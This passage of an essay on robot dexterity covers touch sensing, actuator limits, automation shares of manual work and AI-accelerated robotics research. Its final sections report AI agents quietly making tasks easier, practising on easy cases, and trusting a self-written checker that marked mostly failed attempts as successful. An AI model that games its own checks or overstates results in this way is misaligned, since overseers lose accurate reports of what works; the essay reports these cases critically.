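1. Machine learning mastered speech, images and text only after engineers had found a good way to present each kind of data to a computer.
2. Nobody has found one for touch. People can record sounds and pictures, store them and play them back, but they can't do this with touch.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
4. Companies such as Figure and Tesla train humanoids on video of people's hands, which contains no touch.
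5. Those humanoids will therefore not learn to handle objects as people do, however much video they get.

Speech software illustrates the first step. It cuts sound into short frames and splits each frame into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineers who had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs to hear. Image-labelling networks look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, a design that Kunihiko Fukushima based on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.

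Brooks draws on neuroscience for the third step. The hairless skin of the hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. The four kinds of receptor differ in how quickly they adapt to steady pressure and how large an area they cover. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object that has just begun to slip. Other sensors, in the muscles and tendons, measure stretch and force.

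Two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University show a woman lighting a match with and without feeling in her fingertips. Normally, she takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, but not the rest of her hand, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes about four times as long.

Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of skill. A typical policy maps the latest sensor readings directly to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He thinks no laboratory has come close to real dexterity, so he expects it will take more than ten years to build a profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity.

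There is strong evidence that people rely on touch, but it doesn't prove that a robot needs touch for the same jobs. One reader of Brooks's essay objected that an algorithm could learn a task from other inputs, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks replied that he was arguing only against learning from ordinary cameras. Another reader pointed out that sceptics had once said much the same about language, claiming that computers could not master it without experience of the things words refer to. Brooks himself writes that language models succeeded without that experience, which surprised nearly everyone.

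Robots relying on cameras have also got further than the essay suggests they could. Brooks cited Holson's first list of household tasks as examples of what humanoids couldn't do, and Physical Intelligence's robots have since managed most of them without touch sensing, though not reliably. But Brooks is talking about matching people at every manual job, which nobody has come close to doing.

The fourth step is true of some companies but not of the whole field. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group attached a robot hand to a glove, so that a person's fingers move the robot's fingers about 10 cm away. Touch sensors on the robot record each contact. Columbia Magazine's *Robots Are Getting Touchy-Feely* describes a Columbia University robot that learned with pressure sensors and can grasp eggs and grapes, turn a hex key in its hand and serve food with a spatula. Brooks would like much more of the money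 to go to this kind of work.

### Walking near people

Brooks thinks full-size walking humanoids are also too dangerous to work beside people. Human legs are springy, with tendons that store energy from one step to the next. Today's humanoids have stiff legs and use powerful motors to push themselves upright when they start to tip. If the robot falls anyway, the energy from the motors goes into its fast-moving metal legs.

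The danger from humanoid robots grows quickly with size, even though small ones can seem harmless. Doubling every length makes a robot eight times as heavy, so the same movements take eight times the energy. A fall releases 16 times as much energy, because the heavier body also falls twice as far. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size humanoid when it is walking.

A commenter who appears to work for Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, replied that factories already keep industrial robots in separate cells, and that a humanoid safe enough to leave its cell was about two years away. Brooks was unconvinced. If he is right, the danger would delay robots much more in homes and hospitals than in factories, where they could work apart from people or move on wheels. He expects that in fifteen years "humanoids" will have wheels, and many will have two-fingered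 grippers or suction cups.

### How robot hands compare with human hands

Inference Magazine quotes outdated figures on the strength of robot hands. They come from the newsletter Construction Physics, which said an average man can lift at least 40 kg, or 20 kg per hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kg and the Shadow Dexterous Hand only 4 kg. In July 2026, manufacturers showed much stronger hands at an AI conference in Shanghai. Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026) describes several of them.

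| | Human hand | Robot hands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Lifts about 20 kg (average man) | Linker O30: rated load of 30 kg; Pantheon Hand 20: grip of 500 newtons |
| Independent movements | About 20 to 22 | Often 20 to 22, and 42 in one hand |
| Touch sensors | About 17,000 | Unitree Dex5-1: 94; OmniHand 3 Ultra-M: over 300 points on the palm, plus five fingertip sensors |
| Smallest detail felt by a still fingertip | About 3 mm | 0.03 to 0.1 mm for the best camera-based fingertips |
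| Working life | Decades, with healing | Unproven in factory work |

The strength figures come from manufacturers, and they don't all measure the same thing. If the Pantheon hand squeezes an object from each side with 500 newtons, and the friction coefficient is 0.3, as for the wet glass, friction can hold up 2 × 0.3 × 500 = 300 newtons, or about 31 kg. But a hand that can carry a heavy bag on its bent fingers may still be too weak to pinch hard with its fingertips. The Pantheon hand's listed weight of 290 grams probably leaves out the motors, because its drive is separate from the hand. The O30, which has a drive unit in every joint, weighs 740 grams.

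Counting touch sensors can also mislead, because a camera-based fingertip counts as one sensor but can map thousands of points. It has a small camera behind a soft skin and measures how the skin deforms. Communications of the ACM reports that such fingertips resolve details of 30 to 100 micrometres, whereas people can't tell two points from one if they are closer than about 3 mm. When people slide a finger across a surface, however, they can distinguish textures that differ by only nanometres. They also have receptors all over the hand, so they notice an object slipping against the palm or the side of a finger.

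Robot hands therefore now lag human hands more in durability and in touch across the whole hand than in strength. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. Newer hands may be strong enough, but a trade fair can't show how they will perform after a year on an assembly line.

### Why small, strong hands are hard to build

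A finger joint needs a lot of turning force, or torque, in very little space. To press with a force F at a distance r from the joint, a finger needs a torque of

τ = F × r

To press with 20 newtons at a fingertip 8 cm from the knuckle, a robot finger needs 1.6 newton-metres of torque at the knuckle. techUK's *Robot Actuators* (2025) notes that electric motors work best at high speed and low torque, so the finger needs a gearbox. If a motor small enough for the finger produces 0.01 newton-metres, the gearbox has to slow it by a factor of 160, or more once friction is included.

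The gearbox makes the finger clumsier on contact. Anything that pushes on the fingertip also has to turn the motor through the gears, which multiply the motor's inertia, as felt at the finger, by the square of the gear ratio. At 160 to 1, that is a factor of 25,600. If the finger bumps into a glass, it can't easily give way and may knock the glass over before the control policy reacts.

Friction in the gears may also keep a light push on the fingertip from reaching the motor, where a change in current could have revealed it. The gears have a little play between their teeth, so the exact position of the fingertip is uncertain. Touch sensors are therefore more necessary in a hand with heavily geared fingers than in one whose fingers move freely.

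A larger motor would need less gearing, but it wouldn't fit in the finger. Shrinking a motor reduces its torque more than its weight. If every dimension is halved, with the same magnet material and the same current per square millimetre of wire cross-section, each wire carries a quarter of the current, the magnetic field acts on half the length of wire, and the force acts at half the distance from the shaft's axis. The torque falls to a sixteenth and the weight to an eighth.

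More current would restore some of the torque, but heat grows with the square of the current. The small motor has more surface for its volume, so it loses heat more easily and can take about 1.4 times the current per square millimetre of wire without running hotter. Even then, it produces only about an eleventh of the original motor's torque. "At very small scales, you get a heater instead of a motor," Jakub Kedzierski of MIT Lincoln Laboratory said in Robohub's *Using electricity and water, a new kind of motor can slide microrobots*.

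The human body avoids this problem by keeping the strongest finger muscles in the forearm, where they pull on tendons. Many robot hands use cables in the same way. The cables rub wherever they bend, and the tension that reaches the far end is

T<sub>out</sub> = T<sub>in</sub> e<sup>−μθ</sup>

where μ is the friction coefficient and θ is the total angle of the bends in radians. With μ = 0.1 and bends that add up to 180 degrees, friction takes 27% of the pull. The loss changes as the fingers bend, so the force at the motor is a poor guide to the force at the fingertip. Cables also stretch and fray, and joints work loose. After some months, a policy that learned on a new hand may be controlling a noticeably different one.

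### Artificial muscles and electronic skin

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded alternatives since 2024. *Robotic Dexterity* (Read, 2024), which set out the programme's reasoning, argues that AI will have a limited effect on dexterity without comparable progress in hardware. The programme's budget has since grown to £94 million, according to ARIA's *Robot Dexterity*, and ARIA has selected 26 teams.

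One of them, Artimus Robotics, makes artificial muscles that need no gearbox. Each is a soft pouch of liquid with electrodes on it. A voltage pulls the electrodes together, which pushes the liquid into another part of the pouch and changes its shape. In ARIA's *Smarter Robot Bodies, one year on*, Artimus reports that its muscles produce ten times as much force for their weight as when the project began, and that it has built a first dexterous manipulator with them. The company is still working on controlling the manipulator and on slow manufacturing steps. Muscles of this type need high voltages and usually shorten by less than 15%, which can be too little to bend a finger fully.

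Another company, Sangtera, wants to put an actuator inside the finger joint itself. The actuator uses voltages to distort a large number of tiny droplets, whose surface tension then pulls on the moving part. The idea comes from Kedzierski's laboratory. *Linear and rotational microhydraulic actuators driven by electrowetting* reports that early devices produced 0.93 kilowatts per kilogram, about the same as the best electric motors, with an efficiency of 60% at full power. But those devices weighed micrograms, and one for a finger joint would have to be at least a million times heavier. Sangtera mainly has to show that the droplets work as well in such large numbers.

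Progress on touch is easier to see. Touchlab, also in the programme, makes an electronic skin called TACTO that detects when an object is about to slip. Its founder, Zaki Hussein, says in ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026) that the skin let a robot hand hold a piece of melting ice, which keeps getting more slippery. The skin also kept working on a Shadow hand that visitors to a robotics conference handled for days. Hussein thinks good slip detection may not need the most elaborate sensors or very fast readings. If so, a robot might manage with far fewer than 17,000 sensors.

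Hussein adds that touch sensors often do well in the laboratory but then wear out too quickly or give inconsistent readings. These problems are hard to avoid because the sensor has to be soft enough to deform around an object and sits where the hand rubs against things. Rich Walker, a director of Shadow Robot, suggests opening lids as a test of progress. Zheng and colleagues' robot has already unscrewed a bottle cap, but Walker wants to see a robot do it reliably with bottles of different sizes and materials, and recover when something goes slightly wrong.

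### What people can do without touch

Binder agrees that robot hands are much worse than human ones but thinks this matters little for most work. People with numb fingertips or split-hook prostheses still do skilled jobs, so intelligence can make up for a poor hand, and AGI would have plenty of it. He asks readers to consider how many tasks they could still do in mittens, if slowly.

Read argues that the same adaptability can mislead engineers. When a person succeeds at a task by controlling a crude robot, engineers conclude that the hardware is good enough and work on the software. But the person's brain may have been compensating for a bad design, and doing the same with a computer may cost more than building a better hand. This objection is weaker for AGI than for today's software because AGI should be able to compensate too, though it might need a lot of computing power for every grasp.

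The medical evidence supports Binder on simple lifting. In *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, people with numbed digits lifted a 665-gram object without dropping it and gripped it about as hard as before. Earlier studies found worse results. *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture* (Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) cites one in which seven of ten people with numbed fingertips dropped an object. The difference may come from the grip, because the earlier studies used a pinch between two numbed digits.

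Fine work is also possible with numb fingers, but it is slower. Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025), in *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, numbed the thumb and two fingers of 11 people, who then moved metal pegs 6 mm wide in and out of holes only half a millimetre wider. All of them could do it, but they took markedly longer and controlled their force less well, so sight made up for only part of the lost touch. In the first group of five, the eyes normally moved to the next target about 0.16 seconds ahead of the hand when placing pegs. With numb fingers, the lead fell to 0.07 seconds because people were watching their own fingers.

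These volunteers could still feel the position of their fingers. People who have permanently lost both touch and this sense of position do worse. Miall and colleagues studied three of them, all with normal muscle strength, as they picked up 20 everyday objects. They usually held things in sturdier grips instead of pinching with the fingertips. Two needed both hands to get a pencil from the table into a writing position. In another study, a person with a similar condition took about 14 minutes on a pegboard test, ten times as long as normal.

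Unlike these three people, a robot can measure its joint angles exactly. One of the three, known as IW, learned to compensate for much of his loss. After about four decades without touch, he rated only two of 18 everyday tasks as difficult, although he said that most would be difficult or impossible if he did them in the normal way. The other two found at least eight of the tasks difficult or impossible. IW had to work out his own methods, but an AI that discovered equally good ones could copy them to every robot.

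Being slow doesn't necessarily rule a robot out either. A robot that takes four times as long as a person but works 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in five hours. At a tenth of human speed, it does two hours' worth of human work, which might still be worthwhile if the robot were cheap.

Split-hook users are weaker evidence than they seem. The cable that closes the hook usually runs to a harness on the shoulder, so the user can feel how hard the cable is pulling. Many users also have one healthy hand for delicate work. Miall and colleagues note that people with artificial arms complain that they lack the feeling needed for everyday actions.

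In nearly all of these cases, people could watch what they were doing. *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* describes a man, GO, who had lost most of the feeling in his hands. He could trace shapes and tap his fingers while he watched them, but not after about 30 seconds without looking. Even with sight, his hands were "relatively useless to him in daily life".

The largest gap in Binder's evidence is therefore work done out of sight. A reader told Brooks about Kim Stenger, a law clerk born without a sense of touch. Brooks replied that she lives remarkably independently, but that nobody without touch can reach into a bag's inner pocket, tell the objects apart and pull out the right one. Work on hidden connectors and bolts, which Binder thinks may be automated last, poses the same problem.

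Read suggests putting cameras in robots' fingertips. A small camera with a light could let a robot see some work that people have to do by feel, such as reaching a bolt behind a pipe, where the camera has some space. It would help less in a pocket, where the cloth lies against the lens, or when the robot needs to know whether a plug has gone all the way in. Those jobs would need better touch sensors or redesigned equipment.

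### Cheaper hands and cautious factories

More than 20 companies showed dexterous hands at the Shanghai conference. Gasgoo reports that visitors kept asking how many ways a hand could move, whether it could sense touch and what it cost. That same month, Future Human Intelligence announced a hand with 42 independently controlled movements, about twice as many as a human hand. More joints allow more kinds of grip, but they add parts that can break.

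Robot hands are getting cheaper as Chinese suppliers compete. However, Wang (2026) reports in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* that developers have yet to show that multi-fingered hands can do industrial work reliably and at a competitive cost. Factories already have good alternatives. The German company Schunk alone sells more than 1,000 kinds of two-fingered gripper, and warehouses use suction cups so widely that soft packaging has changed to suit them.

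Poor software is part of the reason nobody has proved these hands in factories. Binder points out that companies have little reason to build a body that no existing controller can use well, so today's hands may be worse than what engineers could already make. An AI that could control a good hand would give companies that reason, and the first improvements might come quickly. But factories would be putting such hands to hard daily use for the first time, and many of the faults that appear only after months of wear would not yet have been found.

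## How much physical work needs dexterous hands

Poor robot dexterity delays only the work that needs dexterous hands. Binder estimates that about a third of the work in an economy built to expand itself is manual, and guesses that only a few percent would be too difficult for machines engineers could build today.

### Binder's count of tasks

Binder asks what an economy would need to copy itself. It would need robots and computer chips, the factories that make them, and the mines, power plants and roads that supply those factories. He starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and replaces human labour with the robots and chips that could do the same work. The resulting economy consists mostly of construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry. It has almost no waiters, doctors, teachers or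 lawyers, because building more robots doesn't require them.

That leaves mainly the heavy-industry trades. Binder uses O*NET, a US database of what workers in each job do, to split each occupation into activities. He weights each activity by the number of people who perform it, then sorts the activities by what a machine would need to do them.

| Kind of task | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| No body needed: remote work, or work that automation makes unnecessary | about 53% |
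| Operating a machine, such as a truck or crane | 6% |
| Perception, such as reading an instrument or measuring a part | 8% |
| Manual work in factories | about 16.5% |
| Manual work outdoors | about 10.5% |
| Manual maintenance and repair | about 6% |

The remote work is mostly routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. To replace a crane driver, engineers would add sensors to the crane and let an AI send the control signals. Fixed sensors could do most of the sensing, and a cheap drone could carry a sensor for readings that have to be taken on the move.

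Binder expects factories to be the easiest place to automate manual work, because their owners can remove most of the variation. Outdoor work varies more, and machines have to move around and withstand the weather. He considers maintenance the hardest, since breakdowns are not routine and the worker has to reach into existing equipment.

A lot of manual work, such as carrying boxes or steadying a hanging steel beam, takes little dexterity. So if Binder's sorting is right, the share that needs dexterous hands is at most a third.

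### Weaknesses in the method

The sorting is Binder's own judgement, and such judgements can vary widely. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations and put about 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation. Arntz and colleagues allowed for differences between jobs within an occupation and got 9%.

Counting people and activities also leaves out how long each activity takes. If four of a pipefitter's ten listed activities are manual but fill 80% of the day, the job still counts as only 40% manual. Similar errors across many trades would make the one-third manual share too low.

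The data also cover only American workers. Companies have moved some of the most labour-intensive assembly to lower-wage countries, so American industry may look less manual than its full supply chain.

A task can be manual without being hard for a robot. Binder says the rigorous approach would be to grade every construction task from already demonstrated to truly hard, and that he hasn't done this. He relies instead on a general impression that the work is coarse, the pieces are large and machines supply the force. That is plausible for pouring a concrete slab, but less so for wiring and plumbing, which Binder groups with maintenance.

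### Changing the work to suit machines

A worker who grinds excess metal off a casting needs hands to hold the grinder, but a robot arm can have the grinder bolted to its wrist. Factories worldwide already have five million industrial robots, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). According to Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped*, people still do much of the grinding because every casting comes out slightly different and a fixed program can't adjust. AGI could inspect each casting and plan the cuts. An existing plant would need room for the arm and usually a fence around it, but most of the cost of installing a robot today is for setup, and much of that setup is planning and programming that AGI could do quickly.

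Repair can also need less dexterity. Fixing a faulty part inside a cramped cabinet takes nimble fingers, whereas pulling out the whole module and sliding in a spare may take only a firm grip. Airlines and data centres already swap modules this way, then scrap the faulty one or repair it on a bench. Owners of older machines that don't come apart this way would have to rebuild them or wait to replace them, and heavy equipment can last for decades.

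Prefabrication moves installation work into a factory. Suppliers can ship an entire power room, already wired and tested, for a crane to lower into place. This saves time on a new site, but in an existing building someone first has to shut down and remove the old power room, which is the cramped and irregular work that prefabrication otherwise avoids.

Engineers can also design connectors that are easy for machines to join. Dowel pins align two modules as they come together, so the robot doesn't have to feel for the fit, and undersea construction already uses fittings that machines can join. But a connector works only if both halves match, so a plant that adopts the new kind has to replace the equipment at both ends of the cable or have someone fit adapters by hand.

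Nobody has a good estimate of how long it would take to rebuild the world's existing industrial facilities like this. Forethought notes that a new factory takes one to two years to build, and that building much faster would be very expensive. Design would take additional time, though AGI could shorten it. Policy Gradients compares the change to the arrival of electric motors. Factory owners gained little when they first put motors where the steam engines had been, and saw large gains only after engineers had rearranged the whole factory floor.

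Industrial plant built before AGI matters less as the economy grows. After three doublings of industrial capacity, it would make up at most an eighth of the total, and builders could have designed the rest for robots. It matters most at the start, when it is the only plant available and has to produce the first robots. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years.

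Humanoids could help in the meantime because they fit into buildings designed for people, but they are not yet very productive. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that in January 2026 UBTech described its Walker S2 humanoids as at most half as efficient as human workers.

### Wire harnesses

Binder calls routing floppy things the "one real holdout" in factory work. His main example is the wire harness, the bundle of cables, connectors and clips that carries power and data around a car. Machines cut and strip the wires and crimp metal terminals onto the ends. People do most of the rest, including laying the wires along their routes and pressing them into clips.

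The manual share of wire harness manufacturing has hardly changed in years. In *Manufacturing automation for automotive wiring harnesses*, Nguyen, Kuhn and Franke (2021) put it at up to 90%. *A Systematic Literature Review of Computer Vision Applications* (2023) found that no practical automated system for final assembly had reached production. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Wire harness manufacturing 2026*, Ingo Busch, speaking about a research project at Audi, estimates that large parts of harness manufacturing and assembly are at most about 10% automated.

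Part of the reason is that a wire, like cloth, changes shape when a robot handles it. Pulling on one end moves the rest, and one loop can hide another from the camera.

*WireCraft* (Zhu, ElMallah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the difficulty lies in seeing where everything is. In its experiments, simulated robot arms were trained to push the plug on a cable into a socket. Policies that received the exact positions of the plug and socket from the simulator succeeded 96% of the time with an Ethernet-style plug and 93% with a DisplayPort plug. Policies trained with the same basic method but using camera images succeeded 18% and 3% of the time. The gap was similar when the task was pressing a wire into a straight channel. A policy with exact information succeeded 82% of the time, while two that learned from examples and used cameras succeeded 19% and 16% of the time.

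So an ordinary gripper can make the right movements, at least in simulation, if the policy knows where the wire is. That supports Binder, who expects robots to handle cables better as AI gets better at predicting how things move. But the tasks were far simpler than handling a car's wiring harness, and policies trained only in simulation did poorly on a real arm.

Variety is another obstacle. The parts in one Volkswagen connector system come in more than 1,000 variants, which can be combined into around 200,000 configurations. Aircraft harnesses are made in small batches, and González Huarte (2025), in *Robot-Assisted Assembly of Wiring Harnesses for Airplanes*, considers complete automation infeasible. As long as wages are low, hiring people costs less than engineering a machine for each variant. AGI would make variety much less of an obstacle, since it could plan the routing for every variant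 itself.

Redesigning the harness has helped less than one might expect. Some carmakers now connect each component to a nearby controller instead of running long wires across the vehicle. This replaces one large harness with several short ones, which machines can handle more easily, but it also crowds many connectors onto each controller. Volkswagen merged two harnesses into one in its ID. Polo, which eliminated six couplings and reduced costs. The longer harness is presumably harder for a robot to handle, so the cheapest design for human workers may not suit machines.

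Other approaches change the material. Researchers in Karlsruhe stiffen cables so that industrial robots can bend them predictably, according to idw, a German science news service. Some attempts to automate sewing stiffen cloth with chemicals for the same reason.

The Audi project, which developed the harness, the process and the equipment together, had the most encouraging result. Busch says its demonstrator reached about 90% automation. Assembly Magazine's *Wire Processing Assembly* reports that the project took three years. Redesign can therefore work, but a carmaker has to change the product and the factory at the same time, and the 90% figure comes from a demonstrator rather than a production line. Assembling the harness for a complete vehicle is still largely manual.

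Harnesses matter beyond cars because robots contain cables as well. If nobody automates this work, people will have to wire the robots.

### What a small remainder can hold up

Suppose machines can do everything except one task in twenty. Binder argues that production could still grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the one that remains. In general, if people must do a share s of the work, output can grow by a factor of up to

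1 / s

If 3% of the work can't be automated, output can rise to at most about 33 times today's level. If robots can't do any manual maintenance and repair, the limit is about 17 times. Even if they could do none of the manual work, which is a third of the total, output could triple. Bringing in workers from outside heavy industry would raise all these limits.

The formula assumes that people can move to wherever the remaining work is and learn to do it. It also counts only labour, and a task that takes little labour can still cause a long wait. If a production line has 50 machines that each run for 1,000 hours between faults, and any fault stops the line, it will stop after about every 20 hours of running. If a technician takes 24 hours to arrive and fix the fault, the line runs for 20 hours out of every 44, or 45% of the time. With a technician on site who needs one hour, it runs 95% of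 the time.

*Toward deep automation* argues that the hardest tasks matter least because they are rare and not part of the continuous flow of production. These tasks do take little labour, but rare repairs still limit output unless someone who can do them is close by. A company with thousands of automated plants would need such people at every plant.

### People as the AI's hands

AGI could also make the remaining workers more productive. In the stage that Forethought calls AI-directed human labour, manual workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches what they do and advises them in real time. It also improves the running of whole factories and coordinates large projects. The estimate of a roughly tenfold gain in physical output comes from multiplying three factors:

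2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12 ≈ 10

The first factor would require coaching to make average workers about as good as the best. Two studies that Forethought cites imply that a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 700, produces 1.6 or 1.9 times the average. An AI coach can supply knowledge and catch mistakes, but it can't supply strength or practised movements, so doubling output looks optimistic for skilled trades. David Manheim objected that the estimate may be far too low, because the best workers can be many times better than the average. Such large gaps are more likely in research or programming than in manual work, where, if Erdil is right, people differ much less.

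The factor of three comes from differences between companies. In the studies Forethought uses, a company two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average one. Some of this gap comes from good management, which AGI could copy quickly, and some comes from better machines, which other companies would have to buy. Forethought allows for this by using two standard deviations instead of three. The best companies may also employ better workers, in which case the calculation counts the same advantage twice.

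Doubling the number of manual workers would require a great many office workers to move into manual jobs after AI takes over their work. They would have to be willing and physically able, and they would need tools and machines, though they could share existing ones by working night shifts.

The gain is 1.6 × 1.7, or about 2.7 times, with the lower study results for the first two factors and no extra workers. It rises to 1.9 × 3.7 × 2, or about 14 times, with the higher results and twice as many workers. Forethought presents its tenfold figure as rough, and it is towards the optimistic end of this range. Supplies of materials and energy would also have to keep up. Even in Binder's model of a build-out with robots, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

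If people do the manual work that robots can't, the immediate limit on output becomes the number of people instead of robot dexterity, and people need sleep and can't be manufactured. How much this matters depends on how long robots take to learn the remaining tasks. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. At that pace, output would take a little over four years to grow twentyfold, and longer given the slow start. If robots mastered the last 5% of tasks in that time, their lack of dexterity would hardly slow growth. If people still had to do all the manual work, the number of people would limit output before it had doubled twice.

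If every factory still needs people to connect its cables, those workers can stop production by refusing, even if they do only a small share of the labour.

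## Whether AI researchers could solve robotics quickly

How long factories would still need those workers depends on how quickly researchers could get robots to do the rest of the work. After AGI, AIs could do much of the research. Forethought points out that a company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it has trained one. Robotics has never had anything like that many researchers. Brooks recalls that Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks at MIT by 1961, yet robot hands are still clumsy. If progress has been slow because too few people worked on robotics, millions of AIs might do decades of research in a few years.

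Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario AI 2027, expects faster progress, though from superintelligence rather than AGI. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an account of an interview, he thinks AIs will pour resources into robotics once their inability to act in the physical world starts to limit them. They would then create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories.

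Inference Magazine replies that physical work would still limit how fast robotics advances, because AI could shorten the building and testing of prototypes but not skip it. Someone choosing magnets for a new robot shoulder, for example, has to balance strength against weight, durability and ease of manufacture, and simulations may not resolve all of these trade-offs. Developing new materials also requires physical work, because AI models that predict how a material behaves have to be trained on laboratory measurements.

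### How physical work limits the speed-up

The size of this effect depends on how much of a research programme is physical. Let f be the share of its duration taken up by physical work that nobody can hurry, and suppose AI does the rest k times faster. The whole programme then goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / k)

S can't exceed 1/f, however large k becomes. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors when only part of it can use them.

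Suppose it takes ten years to develop a better robot hand, with six spent on design, programming and analysis and four on building and testing. If AI does the desk work 100 times faster, the six years shrink to 22 days, but the programme still takes about 4.1 years. AI that was 1,000 times faster would save only another 20 days. Thirty years of research could fit into three only if physical work made up no more than a tenth of it.

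A laboratory can also shorten the four years by running trials on many robots at once and by planning its experiments so that it needs fewer trials. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding robots by giving each of up to eight coding agents its own two-armed robot. The agents tested different ideas and copied whatever worked for the others. With eight robots instead of one, the time they needed to master pushing a T-shaped block into place fell from about five hours to two. For inserting pins into holes, it fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

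Eight times as many robots made the research only about two and a half times faster. If a share p of the work divides evenly among the robots and the rest doesn't divide at all, eight robots need (1 − p) + p/8 of the time one robot needs. In the block-pushing task this fraction was 0.4, so p ≈ 0.69. With that value of p, even an unlimited number of robots would be only about 3.2 times as fast as one.

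That limit isn't fixed, because some of the lost time went to communication. Agents in the larger group spent more time summarising each other's work and less time operating robots. An AGI that read and wrote faster would lose less time this way.

Suppose that the ten-year programme gains as much from parallel trials as the block-pushing research did, and that better planning halves the number of trials.

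| Assumption | Desk work | Building and testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 6 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI does the desk work 100 times faster | 0.06 years | 4 years | 4.1 years |
| Parallel trials also cut building and testing to 40% | 0.06 years | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |
| Better planning also halves the trials | 0.06 years | 0.8 years | 0.9 years |

These assumptions are generous for hardware, because results from a few hours of pushing blocks may not carry over to years of building hands. Some tests also take just as long however many hands are tested at once. If one of the four years is a year-long wear test and the other three are cut as in the last row, the programme would take about 1.7 years. Engineers can sometimes shorten a wear test by running parts hotter or harder than normal, at the risk of causing faults that ordinary use would not.

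Parallel trials also require robots, workshops and test equipment. Forethought suggests that progress in some technologies may not speed up until industry has begun to expand, because researchers will lack the physical facilities for their experiments.

### Research on robot software

Most experiments with AI as a robotics researcher have focused on software. Eureka and DrEureka automated only particular steps, such as writing reward formulas. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026), Claude did most of the work on training a simulated four-legged robot to walk over rough ground. A person gave general instructions, such as to consult other groups' published settings. Claude edited the code, ran experiments on four graphics processors, stopped runs that had gone wrong and decided what to try next.

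After more than 70 experiments, the best policy lasted the full length of 97% of its trials. Part of this success came from making the problem easier. The simulator kept freezing, and Claude traced the freezes to ground with boxes and stairs. Claude switched to smoother ground, so more experiments could finish, but the robot no longer practised on stairs.

Project Fetch, Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, suggests how much faster the computer work can get. In the original experiment, Ilie and colleagues found that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it on the tasks both completed. They later timed Claude Opus 4.7 at 9 minutes and 35 seconds on four of the tasks, which had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes. In that later run, a researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved Claude's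 commands.

Since S can't exceed 1/f, a speed-up of 38 times implies that physical work took up less than 3% of the slower team's time. But these were mostly computer tasks done by beginners, so physical work probably takes up a much larger share of robotics research as a whole.

Claude failed at the part that depended most on physical feedback. It got the robot behind a beach ball but couldn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back. A researcher with more experience in robotics wrote a program that did this, so the robot was capable of it. Ilie and colleagues also did not ask Claude to develop low-level control of the robot's joints or to design hardware.

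Xiao and colleagues' agents ran their own experiments on real robots. People first helped them build a test station for each task, with limits on the arm's movements, a program that judged success and a way to put the objects back. The agents then worked without people, reading papers, rewriting the training code, running the robots and studying what went wrong. They reached 99% success on tasks such as inserting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie, although the robot was allowed eight retries in each attempt. All three AI systems tested learned to push a block in simulation, but two failed with the real robot because friction and the robot's behaviour varied from trial to trial.

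An agent can save a lot of robot time by thinking harder about each trial. In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent build a rough simulation of a robot's workspace from a photograph, then practise there on tasks it invented. The agent then made a few attempts with the real robot. After each one, it replayed the attempt in the simulation and corrected the simulation if the result was different. It then came up with several possible fixes and compared them in simulation before using the robot again.

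With ten minutes of robot time per task, this method succeeded in 26 of 30 real-world attempts at folding towels, scanning barcodes and handling plates, compared with three for the best alternative. It worked with a crude simulation of cloth, so it doesn't depend on simulating soft materials accurately. Hu and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much robot time the alternative would have needed to catch up, but it suggests that halving the number of trials is a cautious assumption for software.

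Agents that test their own work can also overestimate how reliable it is. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents practise five tasks on a real two-armed robot for up to 12 hours each. For most tasks, practice stopped early if the agent succeeded ten times in a row, which happened in six runs. A person then set up ten new scenes for each task. Only one of the six resulting programs succeeded in all ten scenes, and two succeeded in only four.

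The agents had been practising on easy cases without realising it, because they reset the objects themselves between attempts. When one agent practised pushing the T-shaped block, only 10 of its 64 starting positions required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 in the test. In a simulated experiment, another agent wrote a program to check whether it had put objects in the right place. The program marked 699 later attempts as successful when 91% of them had failed, and the agent kept relying on it.

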